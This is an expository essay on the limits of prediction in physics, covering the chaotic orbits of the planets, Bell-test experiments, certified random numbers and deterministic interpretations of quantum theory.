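Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but they can't predict the planets' positions indefinitely. In 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, like the weather. An error in their positions grows roughly tenfold every 10 million years. If we misjudge the Earth's position by 15 metres today, the error will be about 150 metres in 10 million years and 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so by then we won't know where on its orbit the Earth is.

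If the planets were alone, each tenfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast of their orbits by another 10 million years. In 2011 Laskar and colleagues showed that the asteroids Ceres and Vesta prevent this. The asteroids' orbits are far more chaotic, so measuring them ten times better extends their forecast by roughly 100,000 years or less, and their small pulls eventually disturb the Earth. The team concluded that nobody will be able to calculate the precise shape of the Earth's orbit more than about 60 million years into the future or the past.

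In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau computed 2,501 possible futures of the solar system, each covering 5 billion years. The starting states differed only in the size of Mercury's orbit, in steps of 0.38 millimetres. The largest and smallest orbits differed by less than a metre, and all of them agreed with the astronomical measurements. In about 1% of the futures, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of these, the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.3 billion years, and Mercury, Venus or Mars could then collide with the Earth.

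The 1% probability is a share of the starting states that fit our measurements. According to the equations, the present state already determines which future will happen, but predicting it would require impossible precision. Over 5 billion years an error grows tenfold about 500 times, so a forecaster would need to know the planets' positions to about 500 more decimal places. For a position measured in metres, 15 decimal places already reach the size of an atomic nucleus.

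The probability also depends on the rule. When Laskar and Gastineau left out the effects of Einstein's theory of relativity, which turn Mercury's orbit by an extra 43 seconds of arc per century, more than half of the futures became unstable instead of 1%. In 2025 Nathan Kaib and Sean Raymond added the pull of passing stars, which earlier simulations had mostly ignored, and found that this raises the odds of an unstable Mercury by 50% to 80%. Frigg and colleagues found the same weakness in the fish pond, where a small error in the rule spoiled the probabilities as well as the exact forecast.

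### Bell tests

In quantum physics, chance seems to play a role even when measurements are free of error. A carbon-14 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years. An atom that is already ten thousand years old has the same chance as a new one, and physicists know of no measurement of either atom that would show when it will decay. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (Svozil, 2019) quotes Max Born, who asked in 1926 whether physicists might one day discover inner properties of atoms that determine such outcomes. Born doubted it and wrote, "I myself am inclined to give up determinism in the world of atoms."

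In 1964 John Bell found a way to test part of this question. A later version is a game for two partners in separate laboratories. In each round, each partner receives a random question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 without knowing the other's question. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when their answers must differ.

Suppose the partners agree on all their answers in advance. To win every round, the first partner's answer to question 0 must match both of the second partner's answers, so those two answers must be equal. But the first partner's answer to question 1 must match one of them and differ from the other, which is impossible if they are equal. The best plan therefore wins for three of the four pairs of questions, or 75% of the time. Choosing between plans at random doesn't help, because the result is an average of plans that each win at most 75%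 of the time. If the partners instead measure two *entangled* particles, which quantum theory describes by a single joint state, and base their answers on the results, the theory predicts that they can win up to 85.4% of the time.

In 2015 a team in Delft, in the Netherlands, played this game with two electrons, each trapped in a diamond, in laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a particle of light, and the two particles met at a station in between. When detectors there registered both in the right way, the electrons had become entangled and a round began. Fast random-number generators chose the questions, and the instruments finished reading the electrons within 4.3 millionths of a second, too soon for light to carry a question from one laboratory to the other. The team counted every round that the middle station announced, so lost particles could not distort the score.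 Over 220 hours, the electrons won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. Partners with a plan would win about 184 on average, and would win 196 or more only about 4% of the time.

Later experiments left no serious possibility that the result was luck. In 2023 a team in Zurich played more than a million rounds with two superconducting circuits joined by a 30-metre cold pipe. They won 75.9% of the rounds, and the probability of winning that often with a plan is less than 1 in 10<sup>108</sup>.

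The experiments rule out every theory, whether deterministic or based on chance, that combines two assumptions. The first is that each answer depends only on the question asked there and on past influences that could have arrived no faster than light. The second is that the questions are independent of those influences. The world could still be deterministic if one of these assumptions is false.

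### Certified random numbers

A Bell test also limits what anyone can foresee. Suppose somebody has a list that correctly gives both answers in every round for every pair of questions. If neither partner's listed answer ever depends on the other's question, the list is just a plan, and the partners win at most 75% of rounds. If some answer does depend on the distant question, a partner holding the list could compare it with their own result and learn something about that question faster than light. So if the partners win more than 75% of rounds and nobody can send messages faster than light, nobody can have such a list. Eric Cavalcanti and Howard Wiseman set out this argument in 2012.

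The limit becomes stricter as the partners win more often. Physicists usually report a quantity *S*, which is eight times the winning rate minus four, so that a rate of 75% gives *S* = 2. Stefano Pironio and colleagues proved in 2010 that if quantum theory is correct, nobody outside the two laboratories can guess one partner's answer with a probability above

1/2 + (1/2)√(2 − *S*²/4).

At *S* = 2, the limit on how often anyone could predict an answer correctly is 100%, so unpredictability is not guaranteed. At a winning rate of 80%, *S* is 2.4 and the limit is about 87%. At the maximum winning rate of 85.4%, the limit is exactly 50%, so the answers are as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, even to someone who built the equipment.

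Inspecting the numbers alone could not establish that they are random. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses, and Khrennikov notes that mathematicians know a universal test for randomness exists but cannot construct it as an algorithm that decides whether an actual sequence is random. A Bell test avoids this problem because it relies on how the numbers were produced.

In 2025 physicists at the University of Colorado and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a public service that works this way. The equipment sends entangled pairs of light particles to two stations about 110 metres apart and plays 15 million rounds in about a minute. Because many particles get lost, the stations win only slightly more than 75% of the rounds, so each answer is very slightly unpredictable. A computer then condenses the answers into 512 nearly perfect random bits. In its first 40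 days the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

The certificate depends on the questions already being random and on no information leaking between the stations. Another team, from JPMorgan Chase and the company Quantinuum, certified 71,313 random bits in 2025 with a single quantum computer and no Bell test. Their guarantee instead assumes that no ordinary computer could have imitated the quantum one in the time allowed. As with pseudorandom sequences, it concerns what a reasoner can compute, not what the present state of the world determines.

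### Whether a better theory could predict more

In 2011 Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued that no extension of quantum theory can improve its forecasts. Their argument uses a longer version of Bell's game, in which each partner makes one of *N* measurements on an entangled particle. The 2*N* possible measurements form a chain that alternates between the partners. Neighbours in the chain almost always give the same result, but the last and first measurements almost always give opposite results.

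Suppose some extra information raises the probability of a 1 for the first measurement from 50% to *p*. The probability for the next measurement in the chain can differ from *p* only by as much as the two results disagree, and so on along the chain. At the end, the reversal requires the probability of a 1 to be close to 1 − *p*. So *p* and 1 − *p* can differ by no more than the total disagreement along the chain, which quantum theory puts at 2*N* sin²(π/4*N*). This total shrinks as the chain gets longer:

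| Measurements per partner | Total disagreement | Highest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.123 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 50.6% |

For an endless chain, *p* must be exactly 50%, so the extra information is useless. Colbeck and Renner then extended the argument to other quantum measurements.

Real equipment can't reach this limit, because every comparison adds some error. If neighbours disagreed an extra 1% of the time, the best chain would have eight measurements per partner, and the experiment could show only that *p* is at most about 66%. The full conclusion therefore assumes that quantum theory's predictions are exactly right. It also assumes that the partners choose their measurements freely, meaning that each choice is connected only to things it could influence at the speed of light or slower.

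Critics, including GianCarlo Ghirardi and Raffaele Romano, objected that the second assumption requires more than free choice. It also requires that the extra information reveal nothing about a distant choice, which excludes by definition any theory in which distant choices have instant effects. The objection is correct, but the practical conclusion still holds. If people had access to the extra information in such a theory, they could use it to send messages faster than light. The argument does not rule out theories in which the information stays hidden, but forecasters could not use that information.

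### Deterministic versions of quantum theory

Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, is a theory of this kind. Every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion by an exact rule. The wave for two entangled particles depends on both positions at once, so measuring one particle can instantly affect the other, which is how the theory accounts for wins in Bell's game.

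Chance enters only through the starting positions. Suppose a magnet deflects a particle up or down, with a 50% chance of each. In simple cases, a particle that starts in the upper half of its wave goes up, and one that starts in the lower half goes down. Measuring which half the particle is in before it reaches the magnet doesn't improve the forecast. The measurement leaves a narrower wave concentrated in that half, and the particle is equally likely to be in the upper or lower half of this new wave, so the chance of each deflection is still 50%.

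Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì showed in 1992 that this holds generally. If the particles' positions were initially distributed as quantum theory requires, the laws prevent anyone inside a Bohmian universe from ever knowing more about them than the wave reveals. Antony Valentini has suggested that some particles from the early universe might not have that distribution. Such particles would allow better forecasts and faster-than-light messages, but nobody has found any.

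The many-worlds interpretation, which began with Hugh Everett in 1957, keeps the wave and drops the particles' definite positions. The wave follows a deterministic equation, and when a measurement has two possible results, both occur, in separate branches of the world. Someone who knew the exact state of the universe could predict every branch, but before the measurement there is no fact about which single result the experimenter will see, because a successor of the experimenter sees each one. The theory's main difficulty is explaining why people should expect results in the proportions that quantum theory gives. Its defenders have derived these proportions from principles of rational choice, but critics doubt that the principles are neutral.

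*Superdeterminism* drops the assumption that the questions are independent of the particles. If events long ago fixed both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices, the particles could carry the right answers to the questions they will be asked. In 2018 an international team ran a Bell test in which they used the colours of light that had left distant quasars billions of years earlier to choose the questions. The results still violated Bell's inequality, so any such common cause must have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago.

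That makes the idea less plausible but can't refute it, because the common cause might date from the beginning of the universe. Many physicists also object that the same excuse could explain away any randomised experiment, including a drug trial. Its defenders, including Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer, reply that the connection would matter only for quantum measurements. Of the three alternatives, superdeterminism might most naturally lead to better forecasts, but no one has yet produced a version that makes any.

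The choice between these theories and genuine chance has so far not changed any forecast made by a reasoner inside the universe.

### Chance with an exact law

Quantum outcomes are unpredictable one at a time, but their frequencies follow an exact law. If physicists prepare an electron with its spin pointing up and measure it along an axis tilted by an angle *θ*, the result is "up" with probability cos²(*θ*/2). This is 75% at 60 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. Over many repetitions, the share of "up" results approaches this probability. In 2010 Urbasi Sinha and colleagues tested the general rule behind such formulas by sending light through three slits. Under this rule, light from each pair of slits can interfere, but there is no extra effect that needs all three. In the experiment, any such effect was less than 1% of the ordinary interference.

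Quantum experiments are a poor model of a universe without statistics. Their results have long-run frequencies, a probability law that fits and a good short summary, all of which a lawless record lacks. Quantum randomness doesn't show that nature has no rules, or that even complete disorder obeys statistics, because quantum results follow a precise probabilistic law.

The experiments can't establish that the law will always hold, because physicists have only a finite list of results, and every finite list is the beginning of some lawless record. It is also the beginning of some record that a program produces, so the results alone can't prove that no rule lies behind them. Conclusions drawn from a Bell test also depend on the premise that nothing can send messages faster than light, which is well supported in our universe but not logically necessary.

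A programmer could write a simulated universe in which this premise is false. The program would look up both questions before filling in the answers, take its apparent randomness from a pseudorandom sequence, and win 85.4% of the rounds. The universe's inhabitants would run the same tests and issue the same certificates of randomness as the physicists in Colorado, although anyone who read the program could predict every bit.
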